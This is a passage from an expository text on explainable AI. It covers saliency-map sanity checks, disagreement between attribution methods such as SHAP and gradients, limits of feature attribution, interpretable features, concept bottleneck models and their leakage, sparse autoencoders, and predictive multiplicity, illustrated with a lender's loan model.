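In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7, and trained networks to memorise the result. These networks reached over 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, as if the network had learned what a 0 looks like. They also compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model, and the two looked strikingly similar. People had found the maps convincing because they traced the object, but that outline can be drawn from the picture alone.

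The test can only rule methods out, because a map that changes when the weights change might still be wrong. The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a follow-up from 2021, used images with several objects and trained different networks to respond to different objects. It found that both Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients passed this version. The paper supports the principle that an explanation must depend on the model, but does not treat the test as a reason to prefer one of these methods to the other. Researchers still use the original procedure, for instance in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

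A saliency map that passes the test may still leave out most of what matters. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog with two almost identical maps, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one of the evidence for "transverse flute". They show where the relevant part of the image is, but not what the network does with it.

### When methods disagree

Different methods can give conflicting explanations even when each is calculated correctly. This can happen even with the lender's logistic regression. The refused applicant had an income of 40,000, a debt ratio of 0.5 and two late payments. Suppose the background borrowers average an income of 50,000, a debt ratio of 0.3 and 0.5 late payments.

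| Method | Income (in thousands) | Debt ratio | Late payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the weight itself) | +0.02 | −3 | −0.8 |
| Input × gradient | +0.8 | −1.5 | −1.6 |
| SHAP (weight × gap from average) | −0.2 | −0.6 | −1.2 |

The gradient ranks the debt ratio first, while the other two methods rank late payments first. Income counts in the applicant's favour in two rows and against them in the third. The gradient measures the effect of a one-unit change, whereas SHAP compares the applicant with other borrowers, but software typically displays either as a bar chart of "feature importance".

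Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies about how often explanation methods disagree. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The interviewees cared about which features came top, in what order, and with which sign, but didn't expect the numbers to match. One recalled a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

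The researchers turned these concerns into six measures and compared six methods on four datasets. With a network trained on data about 4,937 defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the seven features in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was worse for news articles, where the features are words. For most pairs, fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words had the same position in both lists, though this measure is strict because one extra word at the top shifts all the others down. For photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked the importance of patches similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, had a correlation of only 0.001 when compared pixel by pixel.

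Krishna and colleagues then asked 25 academics and practitioners to choose between pairs of conflicting explanations. When participants saw a disagreement, they picked Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time it was on offer and input × gradient 7.0%. A third of their reasons appealed to a method's theory or recent publication, and about another third to a match with their own intuition. Relying on intuition is worrying because an explanation is most useful when the model does something unexpected. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of responses showed either arbitrary rules of thumb or no idea how to resolve disagreements, comes from only 14 participants who had met the problem in their work. Seven had personal rules, five had no answer, and two tried to measure fidelity.

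*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the primary model so that different explanation methods agree more. Users would then see fewer conflicting explanations, but agreement is weak evidence that an explanation matches the model, because two methods may well make the same mistake. Katakam calls it circular to judge methods by whether they agree with each other.

### What an attribution can't reveal

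In the table above, income has a SHAP share of −0.2, even though a higher income always helps in the lender's formula. For a linear formula, a reader can still recover the weight by dividing the share by the gap from the average (−0.2 / −10 = 0.02). Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that no such recovery is possible in general for more flexible models.

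Their theorem covers methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the shares add up to the gap between the output and the background average. It is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's share depends only on that feature's function.

A model with a single feature, income, shows where the trouble comes from. Completeness leaves only one possible share:

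φ = f(x) − (average of f over the background)

Suppose f(x) is 0.4 for an applicant who earns 40,000, and the background average, taken over everyone else, is 0.6. The share is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Neither number in the subtraction depends on the slope of f around 40,000, so one model can rise with income there and another can fall, and both get −0.2. Bilodeau and colleagues extended this result to many features. For any share and any behaviour near the applicant, they construct a model from straight segments that has both.

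They state the result in terms of a user who guesses from the attribution whether raising a feature raises the output. *Sensitivity* is how reliably the user recognises one kind of model, say falling ones, and *specificity* how reliably the user recognises the other. Both refer to the worst case. The theorem is

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the user is not guaranteed to do better than that. This holds under mild conditions, namely that the model family is flexible enough to change its behaviour away from the applicant, as neural networks are, and that some of the background lies outside the neighbourhood in question.

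Training may rarely produce the worst-case models, but Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages. They proved that for curves of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random, the attribution has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time under certain conditions. They also trained ten networks on each of eight real datasets, shifted individual features by up to 10% of their range, and compared the actual effects with the attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing, both on whether to raise or lower a feature and on whether the feature mattered at all. LIME and the gradient methods could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

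They propose to fix this by defining the question and then querying the model directly. To find out whether a higher income would help, the lender can enter 41,000, 42,000 and so on and check the results.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attributions fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also shows that attributions to whole groups of features can succeed where attributions to single features fail.

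Other assessments of SHAP are much more favorable. Sovrano and colleagues gave exact SHAP values 5 out of 5 both for including only relevant features and for omitting none, and gave LIME 2. (ChatGPT drafted the scores, and the researchers then revised all of them based on the literature.) These scores are compatible with Bilodeau and colleagues' findings because the two assessments concern different kinds of faithfulness, which is why a claim that a method is faithful needs to specify what it is faithful to. SHAP divides the gap from the background exactly as its rules require, while Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the result predicts the effect of a change.

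### Suppressor variables

An attribution can describe the primary model exactly and still give a false impression of the world. This happens with *suppressor variables*, features that have no relation to the outcome but improve a prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

Suppose salary predicts repayment, but the lender knows only how much money enters each borrower's account in a month. This inflow is salary plus transfers from the borrower's own savings. The lender also records the transfers, which are unrelated to salary and to repayment. A good model will subtract them:

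score = inflow − transfers

The average borrower earns a salary of 2,500 and transfers 500 from savings, for an inflow of 3,000. An applicant with the same salary transfers 1,500 and has an inflow of 4,000. The applicant's score is 2,500, which is average, but SHAP with marginal values gives inflow a share of +1,000 and transfers a share of −1,000. A loan officer would naturally conclude that people who draw on their savings are bad risks, but there is no such pattern in the data. The applicant might stop the transfers, but that would lower the inflow by the same amount and leave the score unchanged.

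Conditional Shapley values, which take account of related features, reduce the false impression without removing it. If salaries and transfers are normally distributed and vary equally, the share attributed to transfers shrinks from −1,000 to −250. A deletion test wouldn't expose the problem either. A model retrained without the transfers would predict less well, so the test would correctly show that they matter to the model. The mistake is to read a fact about the formula as a fact about borrowers. Rudin makes a similar distinction, noting that "explanation" in this field refers to how a model works, not how the world works.

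### What researchers and practitioners check

Explanations can go wrong in many ways, which is a reason to test them before relying on them. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed both the research literature and the people who use explanation methods.

The literature review covered 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Its stated period is 2023–2024, but its results include ICLR 2025. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 11% formally defined what the explanation should achieve, and 11% included a user study. About 56% claimed to test faithfulness, and 17% proposed a new way to evaluate explanations. A smaller check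 on papers from a computer vision conference and a language-processing conference gave broadly similar results, with fewer formal definitions and somewhat more user studies.

Moshkovitz and colleagues stress that Gemini recorded what papers claimed, not whether the claims were sound. They checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). An error rate of around 12% hardly affects the finding that most papers propose methods, but it makes the two 11% figures rough, because it is as large as they are. The sample also covers more than secondary models. Gemini classed about half of the papers as mainly about models that are interpretable by construction, and only a quarter as mainly about post-hoc explanations of black boxes.

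The second survey covered 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc methods, about 70% of them in academia. Feature attribution was the most common choice, but those who used it named 16 different techniques. Just over half had picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 47.1% because it was popular, and 29.4% because rigorous research supported it. To check that the explanations were correct, 44.1% said they had compared them with expert knowledge, 38.2% had run sanity checks and 35.3% had used a quantitative measure. Respondents could give several answers. Eight people (23.5%) had not evaluated correctness. Five of them assumed the explanations were right because they matched expectations, and three weren't sure. Fifteen people (44.1%) said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and the same number had trouble explaining the results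 to end users.

Yet 44.1% said the methods had helped significantly with their goals, 32.4% said moderately, and only one person reported no help. The authors warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer, and that in earlier research practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood. Still, the answers are plausible, because more than half of the respondents wanted to debug models. An unreliable hint can help with debugging because the engineer can test it, which a refused applicant usually can't do.

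### Why the problem persists

Moshkovitz and colleagues blame missing definitions, arguing that the field invented methods before deciding what an explanation is for. For example, nobody has specified what the size of LIME's neighbourhood should mean to the reader. Tests of explanations have the same weakness. Randomisation, deletion and retraining each measure something different, so a method can pass one test and fail another. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite counterfactuals as a better example because "the smallest change that would alter the decision" is a precise target.

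One objection is that this is an ordinary stage in a young field. Deep learning had working methods long before it had theory, and quick experiments may help practitioners sooner than a search for foundations. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because anyone could see predictions improve, and XAI has none. This seems right for now, since user satisfaction is a weak signal when so many users can't check the explanations they are given. Another objection is that many current methods are too flawed to deserve a theory. The researchers answer that they want goals and tests that would also apply to future methods, and that they are not asking anyone to stop inventing.

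A second diagnosis is that explanations lack causal assumptions. In *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, Karimi (2026) argues that explanations can be judged against a ground truth, which many researchers say XAI lacks. Karimi identifies this ground truth as a *structural causal model*, a set of equations for how each variable depends on its causes. Such a model can be used to calculate what would happen if someone changed one of the variables. Karimi sorts the aims of XAI into six questions about data, models and decisions, and proves that the true causal model is enough to answer all six and that any other model gets at least one wrong.

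The savings example supports this diagnosis, since it takes causal knowledge to see that stopping the transfers would also reduce the inflow. But the second half of the proof assumes most of its conclusion, because it takes as a premise that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions. Karimi defends the theorems as an ideal to approximate and accepts that the proposal trades one hard problem for another. Finding causes from data takes large samples, and several causal structures often fit the same data equally well. For questions about the network's own calculations, the network itself is the causal model, but nobody can follow its billions of parts. Karimi also grants that explanations based on correlations may be enough for spotting patterns, biases or anomalies, and discusses the objection that people reason in terms of objects and forces,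 which such equations capture poorly.

Afroogh and colleagues doubt that either repair would work. They consider it paradoxical to explain a black box through a second model, and they warn that further reform might add to the confusion. They would rather have experts check a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. Their argument is strongest against explanations meant to convey everything a model does. It is weaker against explanations that answer narrow, checkable questions, such as whether this applicant would have got the loan with an income of 45,000. The lender can answer this by running the network again with that income, without a secondary model.

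## What makes a feature understandable?

An explanation can match the primary model perfectly and still be useless to someone who doesn't understand its features. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Need for Interpretable Features* that models "are only as interpretable as their features", even when the models are simple regressions.

### One formula, two sets of features

Suppose the lender uses only income and debt:

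s = 0.5 + 0.02 × (income in thousands) − 3 × (debt ratio)

An applicant with an income of 40,000 and a debt ratio of 0.5 gets s = 0.5 + 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.2, or a repayment probability of 45%, just under the 50% that the lender requires. An income of 50,000 would have been enough.

Data scientists often transform features before training. To standardise a feature, they subtract its average and divide by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. If income averages 50,000 with a standard deviation of 20,000, and the debt ratio averages 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the applicant's values become −0.5 and 2. *Principal component analysis* then replaces the features with uncorrelated mixtures of them. For two standardised features that tend to move in opposite directions, the components are their difference and their sum, each divided by √2. The applicant's components are −1.77 and 1.06,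 and the formula becomes

s = 0.6 + 0.495 × (component 1) + 0.071 × (component 2)

The result is again 0.6 − 0.88 + 0.08 = −0.2. Both versions have two terms and anyone can do the sums, so both are simulatable in Lipton's sense. But an applicant who learns that component 1 was −1.77 can't check that figure or work out how to change it. Earning 10,000 more would change both components at once.

The lender could convert the formula's weights back to weights on income and debt because the formula is linear. A neural network trained on the components has no such weights to convert, and SHAP would attribute its predictions to component 1 and component 2. One remedy is to treat the transformation and the network together as the primary model, so that the explanation method varies income and debt directly.

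### Ten properties of features

Researchers use the phrase "interpretable feature" loosely. Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers that used it or an equivalent, and only 30 offered any definition. Seven of those meant little more than that people had chosen the feature, or would have. Zytek and colleagues propose ten separate properties instead:

| Property | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
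| Predictive | The feature correlates with the outcome | Horsepower, for a car's top speed |
| Model-compatible | The model can run on it | A number, where the model can't accept categories |
| Model-ready | It has the same form as the training data | Standardised horsepower |
| Readable | Users know the words or codes | "Age", but not "x12" |
| Human-worded | The wording is natural to users | "The child has no siblings", but not "the child has siblings: false" |
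| Understandable | It refers to something real that users can reason about | Age, but not the logarithm of humidity |
| Meaningful | Users have reason to think it bears on the outcome | Horsepower, but not the car's colour |
| Abstract concept | It combines measurements into an idea that experts use | "Participation", from hours of video watched and homework attempts |
| Trackable | Users can find the raw data behind it | Average heart rate, shown with the original signal |
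| Simulatable | Users could recalculate it from the raw data | "Total miles travelled per year", but not "test grade over time" with no formula |

The list comes from five projects. In one, social workers used a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse. The model was a linear regression with more than 400 features, all chosen by people and written in ordinary English. Yet the features caused most of the confusion and distrust, more than the model or the type of explanation did. The social workers struggled with phrases such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Another feature, missing dates of birth for two parents, was readable and predictive but not meaningful. It lowered the risk score, and one social worker couldn't imagine why it would protect a child.

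In a project on complications after heart surgery, separate models made the predictions and SHAP showed clinicians how much each feature had contributed. They found features such as average heart rate harder to interpret than the original signals. Security analysts found raw network logs more useful than summary features because they had to look up the specific web domains a suspect computer had contacted. Satellite engineers needed to know which readings were real and which the software had filled in. In online education, the most useful features were broad ideas such as participation, as long as instructors could see where they came from.

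This evidence comes from practical experience, not a controlled test. Zytek and colleagues report no experiment that showed the same people the same explanation with two different sets of features. They also call their taxonomy partial. In these projects, they worked mainly with people who make decisions, not with the people affected by them.

### From model-ready to interpretable

Many of the steps that prepare features for a model make them harder for people to understand. Zytek and colleagues therefore want software to also transform features into a more understandable form for explanations. In their example, which uses data on forest land in Colorado, standardisation turns an elevation of 3,179 metres into 0.784, and the software should turn it back for the explanation. *One-hot encoding* splits a category into yes-or-no features, such as "area is Rawah: true" and "area is Neota: false",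 which the software can merge into "wilderness area: Rawah". Other transforms mark values that the software filled in, or replace an arbitrary range such as "2,525 to 3,192 metres" with a natural one such as "subalpine", which means more to a forester.

Undoing standardisation loses no information, but converting values to ranges or combining features does, which can lower fidelity. Zytek and colleagues warn that the developer of a model for predicting reoffending could put race into a broad feature called "socioeconomic factors". If race added 0.3 to someone's risk score and steady work lowered it by 0.3, the combined feature would appear to have no effect.

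### Understandable to whom?

Whether a feature is understandable depends on who is reading it. A developer who suspects a scaling error needs to see the value the model received, such as 0.784, because converting it to metres could hide the fault. A doctor knows what a pulse trace looks like before trouble starts, and may learn more from the trace than from a clearly described average. A loan applicant may know little about either machine learning or lending, and even "debt ratio" needs a definition for someone who doesn't know whether rent counts.

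Sokol and Flach distinguish between functional understanding, which is enough to use something, and structural understanding of how and why it works. People can operate a light switch without knowing about electrons. Similarly, a loan applicant can often manage with functional understanding, such as knowing that paying off a car loan would help, but the developer needs structural understanding. A requirement for understandable features must therefore specify who needs to understand them, and explaining one model may require several sets of features.

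### Imposing concepts on images

A single pixel means nothing, even to an expert. Words are easier to understand, although their meaning depends on the words around them. LIME groups pixels into patches, but a highlighted patch over a knee joint doesn't show whether the network responded to a bone spur or to a narrow gap between the bones.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built named features into the network. One part predicts human-chosen concepts, such as "bone spurs", from the image, and another predicts the label from those concepts alone. They used 10 concepts to grade arthritis from 36,369 knee X-ray records, and 112 concepts, such as wing colour, to identify 200 bird species from 11,788 photographs.

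They compared three ways to train the two parts. *Independent* training teaches the label part on the true concepts. *Sequential* training teaches it on the concepts that the finished image part predicts. *Joint* training adjusts both parts together to minimise

(error on the label) + λ × (error on the concepts)

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. The X-ray errors below are typical distances from the correct grade on a scale from 0 to 3.

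| Model | X-rays: error in grade | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Using the concepts did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, but it did on the birds. The concepts also let people correct the model. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can switch that concept off and get a new grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing two predicted concepts with the recorded human readings, the X-ray error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3. In another test, they pasted the birds onto backgrounds that differed between training and testing. The joint bottleneck got 48.2% of species wrong, compared with 62.7% for the standard network, probably because each concept had appeared against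 many backgrounds.

The main practical drawback is that somebody has to label the training images with every concept. The explanations also depend on the assumption that only the concepts pass through the bottleneck, which soon turned out to be doubtful.

### Information leakage

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained joint X-ray models with a single concept each. These models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, while models given the true value of the same concept had errors of 0.59 to 0.80. The predicted concept was more useful than the true value, so it must have carried other information, a problem called *information leakage*. Saliency maps for the concept "wing pattern" also covered the whole bird, although Margeloiu and colleagues caution that such maps may not suit these models.

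Leakage can occur even when the two networks are trained separately. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to recognise two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", in images of handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. They then trained a second network to predict from these two concepts whether the digit was odd or even. The correct answer for both concepts was always "no", so the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

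The concepts carry extra information because they are probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so it may get a slightly higher probability of being a 4. The second network learns to identify the digit from these small differences. Rounding the probabilities to yes or no removes much of this information, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts could still carry more information than expected.

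Researchers now have several tests for leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes one that shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. If predictions depend only on what the concepts mean, accuracy should fall to chance. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, while an earlier method that needs no human concept labels leaked strongly. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures how much more information a predicted concept carries about the label than the true concept does. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052 and a model that represents each concept by a list of numbers scored 0.098, which fits a warning in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) that richer representations tend to leak more. The lowest score, 0.002, went to a model that predicts the label from the image instead of the concepts,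 so a low score can mean that the concepts play little part in the prediction.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) replies that some leakage is necessary because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. With only 22 bird concepts, a model with minimal leakage identified 47.6% of species correctly, while a model with 500 extra unnamed values reached 73.3%. The paper calls leakage *benign* if the extra values supply what the concepts lack and the information about each concept stays in its own place, where a person can correct it. To encourage this, training also penalises errors that remain after the predicted concepts are replaced with the correct ones. For a typical species, about four of the five largest weights were the same in both models.

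That overlap suggests the leaky model uses the named concepts sensibly. But the unnamed values presumably account for most of the extra 26 percentage points, and a list of concepts leaves them out. Espinosa Zarlenga answers that a partial explanation of an accurate model is better than an equally partial explanation of an inaccurate one. This is reasonable as long as the reader knows the explanation is partial.

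Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, proved that correcting a concept can fail to help even when Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions hold. In their bird models, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the average error. But users will usually correct only a few, and in 91.2% of the sampled sequences of corrections, the error was at some point higher than with no corrections. A new training penalty cut this to 51.4%. The increases were mostly small, and the penalty made them smaller, so the finding is mainly a reason not to assume that every correction helps.

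### Finding concepts with sparse autoencoders

Instead of choosing concepts in advance, researchers can look for those a network has already learned. Individual neurons are a poor place to look, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small secondary network that tries to separate these combinations:

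1. Run many inputs through the original network and record the values of the neurons in one layer. Call the list of values for one input a.
2. Convert a into a new list h, often a longer one, with h = ReLU(E(a − b) + c). E is a table of weights, b and c are lists of adjustable numbers, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero.
3. Use h to reconstruct the original values: â = Dh + b. Each entry in h has its own column in D, which is the combination of neurons it stands for.
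4. Adjust E, D, b and c to minimise ‖a − â‖² + λ × (sum of the entries in h), averaged over all inputs.

The first term in step 4 rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards one that uses few entries. Suppose a layer has two neurons and D has three columns of length 1: (1, 0) for stripes, (0, 1) for feathers and (0.71, 0.71) for red. If an image produces the values (0.71, 0.71), the autoencoder could reconstruct them from 0.71 of stripes and 0.71 of feathers, or from 1 of red. The second term favours red because its total is 1 rather than 1.42.

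This assumes that few concepts are present at once, which isn't always true. A striped, feathered animal would produce the same two values. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, which makes such coincidences less likely. *Discover-then-Name* (2024), an early method for building concept bottlenecks this way, finds that the concepts are often ones people recognise, but acknowledges that sparsity doesn't guarantee this.

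The entries also have no names, and there can be more than 100,000 of them, too many for people to inspect. According to *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026), the usual solution is to collect inputs that activate an entry and ask a language model what those inputs have in common.

### From found concepts to a bottleneck

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) combined both approaches in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on an image classifier and discarded the autoencoder's rarely active entries. To name each remaining entry, they showed GPT-4.1 ten images that activated the entry strongly, with the relevant areas highlighted, and ten that didn't activate it. GPT-4.1 then labelled up to about 1,000 images per concept by whether they showed the concept. De Santis and colleagues used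 these labels to train a new concept layer on top of the original network, followed by a linear formula that predicts the class. This produced 278 concepts for birds, 73 for skin lesions and 2,648 for ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes.

To keep explanations short and limit leakage, they made the linear formula sparser until about five concepts, on average, accounted for at least 95% of the total contributions to a class's score. MIT News' *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* describes this as a restriction to five concepts per prediction, but individual predictions can use more. At this setting the accuracies were:

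| Model | Source of the concepts | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original black box | None | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| De Santis and colleagues | The network itself | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM, modified | Language model, with an object detector for labelling | 69.1% | 64.6% | Too costly to run |
| LF-CBM | Language model | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| *Discover-then-Name*, better version | A general image-and-text network | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |

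The new method beat every other bottleneck but scored three to seven percentage points below the black box. The comparison with *Discover-then-Name* is less direct because that method works only with a different underlying network.

High accuracy alone would not show that the concepts matter. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the concept names in the original version of VLG-CBM with random phrases such as "bird pizza", the model still nearly matched the black box's accuracy with one or two concepts per prediction. This happened because the labelling procedure looked for each concept only in images of the species assigned to it, so a "concept" could become another name for the species. The table therefore uses a modified version. Their own model did better with real concepts than with random words at three to five concepts per prediction, but this advantage largely disappeared at ten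 or more. Random words did much better than chance even with few concepts per prediction, so limiting the number of concepts reduces leakage but does not eliminate it.

These explanations can help locate a mistake. In one case the model misclassified a skin lesion as basal cell carcinoma, largely because it had detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that concept to zero corrected the classification. But De Santis and colleagues trained the new model's linear formula on the true classes, not on the black box's answers. The explanation therefore applies to the new model, which replaces the original classifier, and doesn't necessarily show why the original reached a particular decision.

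### Wrong names

A name such as "blue-white veil" is a hypothesis about what an entry in the autoencoder responds to, so De Santis and colleagues trained the concept layer on fresh labels instead of putting the names directly on the entries. These labels also contain errors. When GPT-4.1 labelled bird attributes that people had already labelled, it agreed with them 65.9% of the time given only the name and 69.5% with example images. Showing it one image at a time raised agreement to 74.0%, but would have increased the cost for ImageNet from $370 to $9,250. Some of the disagreement is probably due to the human labels, which came from non-experts and are known to be unreliable. ImageNet accuracy fell from 72.2% to 56.8% when a weaker open-source model replaced GPT-4.1, so better models may well improve the results.

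Some concept names are readable but make no sense. For one image of a melanoma, *Discover-then-Name* gave "magnesium" and "ted" as its leading concepts. Wrong names are harder to notice when they sound plausible. De Santis and colleagues found skin-tone terms among the concepts for ordinary moles, and suspect that GPT-4.1 misread the highlighting around the mole.

Two other projects filter the concepts. Researchers from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and universities score each autoencoder entry on how interpretable it is and how well it can steer the model's output, then remove the weak entries and add concepts that the user specifies. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses language models to score the proposed concepts and discards those that are hard to see or that describe a shortcut, such as the background of a photograph. Discarding shortcuts makes sense when building a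 better classifier, but it would be a mistake when explaining an existing one, because its developers need to know if it relies on the background.

Even a correctly named concept explains only the last step of a prediction. De Santis and colleagues point out that the linear formula is interpretable, but the part of the network that detects the concepts is still a black box. A dermatologist can check the image for a blue-white veil, but the patient probably can't.

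## What would make a learning process transparent?

Someone who understands every feature in the lender's formula can still ask why a late payment has a weight of −0.8 and not −0.4. For logistic regression, the answer is that −0.8 fits the 50,000 past loans better. A neural network's weights are much harder to justify in this way, even for the people who trained it.

### Model, design and algorithm

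Roscher and colleagues divide transparency into three kinds, which they illustrate with kernel methods and neural networks. *Model transparency* means someone can write down the model's overall structure. *Design transparency* means the designer had reasons for choosing each component. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns how the learning algorithm arrives at a particular solution.

A *kernel* is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. A lender could use one to score an applicant by comparing them with past borrowers:

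f(x) = Σ αᵢ × k(x, xᵢ)

Here x is the applicant, xᵢ is past borrower number i, k is the kernel, and αᵢ is the weight that training gives to that borrower. The model is transparent because it is just this sum. The design is transparent if the lender can defend its choice of k. Roscher and colleagues think the choice between a linear and a nonlinear kernel is usually easy to defend, but the choice of the popular Gaussian kernel, which relies on straight-line distance, may not be. The lender would have to explain, for example, why a gap of 10,000 in income should count as much as a particular gap in debt ratio. A distance measure based on knowledge of lending would be easier to justify.

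Kernel methods do best on algorithmic transparency. Finding the weights is a convex optimisation problem, which one can picture as a bowl with a single lowest point. Every run that reaches that point finds the same weights, so anyone with the data can reproduce the model. The lender loses some of this transparency if it takes shortcuts, such as stopping the search early.

A neural network also has model transparency in this sense, because its designers can write out how each layer turns inputs into outputs. (Lipton's simulatability is a much stricter standard.) Its design is transparent only where knowledge of the subject guided it, and engineers often choose the number and size of the layers by rule of thumb. The training rule, *stochastic gradient descent*, fits on one line:

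new parameters = old parameters − (learning rate) × (gradient of the error on a small batch of examples)

Engineers usually choose the learning rate and the batch size by rule of thumb. The error surface of a neural network has many valleys, and the one where training ends depends on the random starting values and the random order of the examples. This makes the solution hard to reproduce.

The lender can partly solve this by saving the *random seed*, the number from which the computer generates all its random choices. With the same seed, data, code and hardware, the lender can often train the same network again. But the lender still has no reason for using seed 1 instead of seed 2, and so may know every detail of the algorithm without knowing why it produced this network instead of another.

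### Equally accurate models, different decisions

This matters because equally accurate models can disagree about individuals, which is called *predictive multiplicity*. Suppose the lender trains two networks with different seeds, and each is right about 9,000 of 10,000 test applicants. If 500 of the mistakes are common to both, each network also makes 500 mistakes of its own, so they disagree about 1,000 people. The first network might give one of those applicants a 49% probability of repayment and refuse the loan, while the second gives 52% and approves it. SHAP could correctly attribute the refusal to late payments, but it wouldn't show the applicant that a different seed would have led to approval.

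To find out how common such cases are, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained networks of four designs on five kinds of medical images, including X-rays, breast ultrasounds and pictures of blood cells. For each combination of design and image type, they trained a group of 50 networks that differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. Accuracy within a group varied by up to 16%, but a statistical test could distinguish only two of the 1,000 networks from the best in their group. A hospital would therefore have had no sound basis for choosing between the rest, though the small test sets may have hidden real differences.

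The share of images on which the 50 networks did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds. This measure is strict, because an image counts even if only one network differs from the rest. Lockfisch and colleagues also cite an earlier result that two independently trained networks should disagree about as often as each is wrong, if their probabilities are well calibrated. The two lending networks above fit this pattern, with 10% errors and 10% disagreement. However, the 50-network experiment varied only one source of randomness. Engineers also make choices about the data, the design and the training settings, so the full multiplicity is probably larger.

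More accurate networks disagreed less. When Lockfisch and colleagues replaced a 5.3-million-parameter design with a 19.5-million-parameter one, accuracy on breast ultrasounds rose from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 networks agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. Agreement hardly changed on the image types where the larger design was hardly more accurate. Lockfisch and colleagues recommend using several networks together and sending a case to a human expert when the networks disagree. The lender could do the same, but it would have to train many networks instead of one, and it would still miss cases that every network gets wrong.

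An arbitrary score doesn't always lead to an arbitrary decision. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two models with the same features and procedure but slightly different historical data. The models were about equally accurate, yet they put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, next to each application. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two models disagreed strongly.

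The officers treated the score as one input among many, and the university used no cut-off. The same result could also occur if the officers paid little attention to either score. Applicants do not have the protection of human judgement when a lender automatically refuses everyone below 50%. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) counts conflicting predictions from equally well-supported models among the grounds for overturning a decision.

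### Tracing an output to its training examples

The lender may not be able to justify its choice of random seed, but it can ask which past loans led the network to refuse an applicant. *Training-data attribution* estimates how much particular training examples affected an output. The lender could measure this directly by removing one loan, retraining the network and comparing the results, but doing so for each of 50,000 loans would mean training 50,000 new networks.

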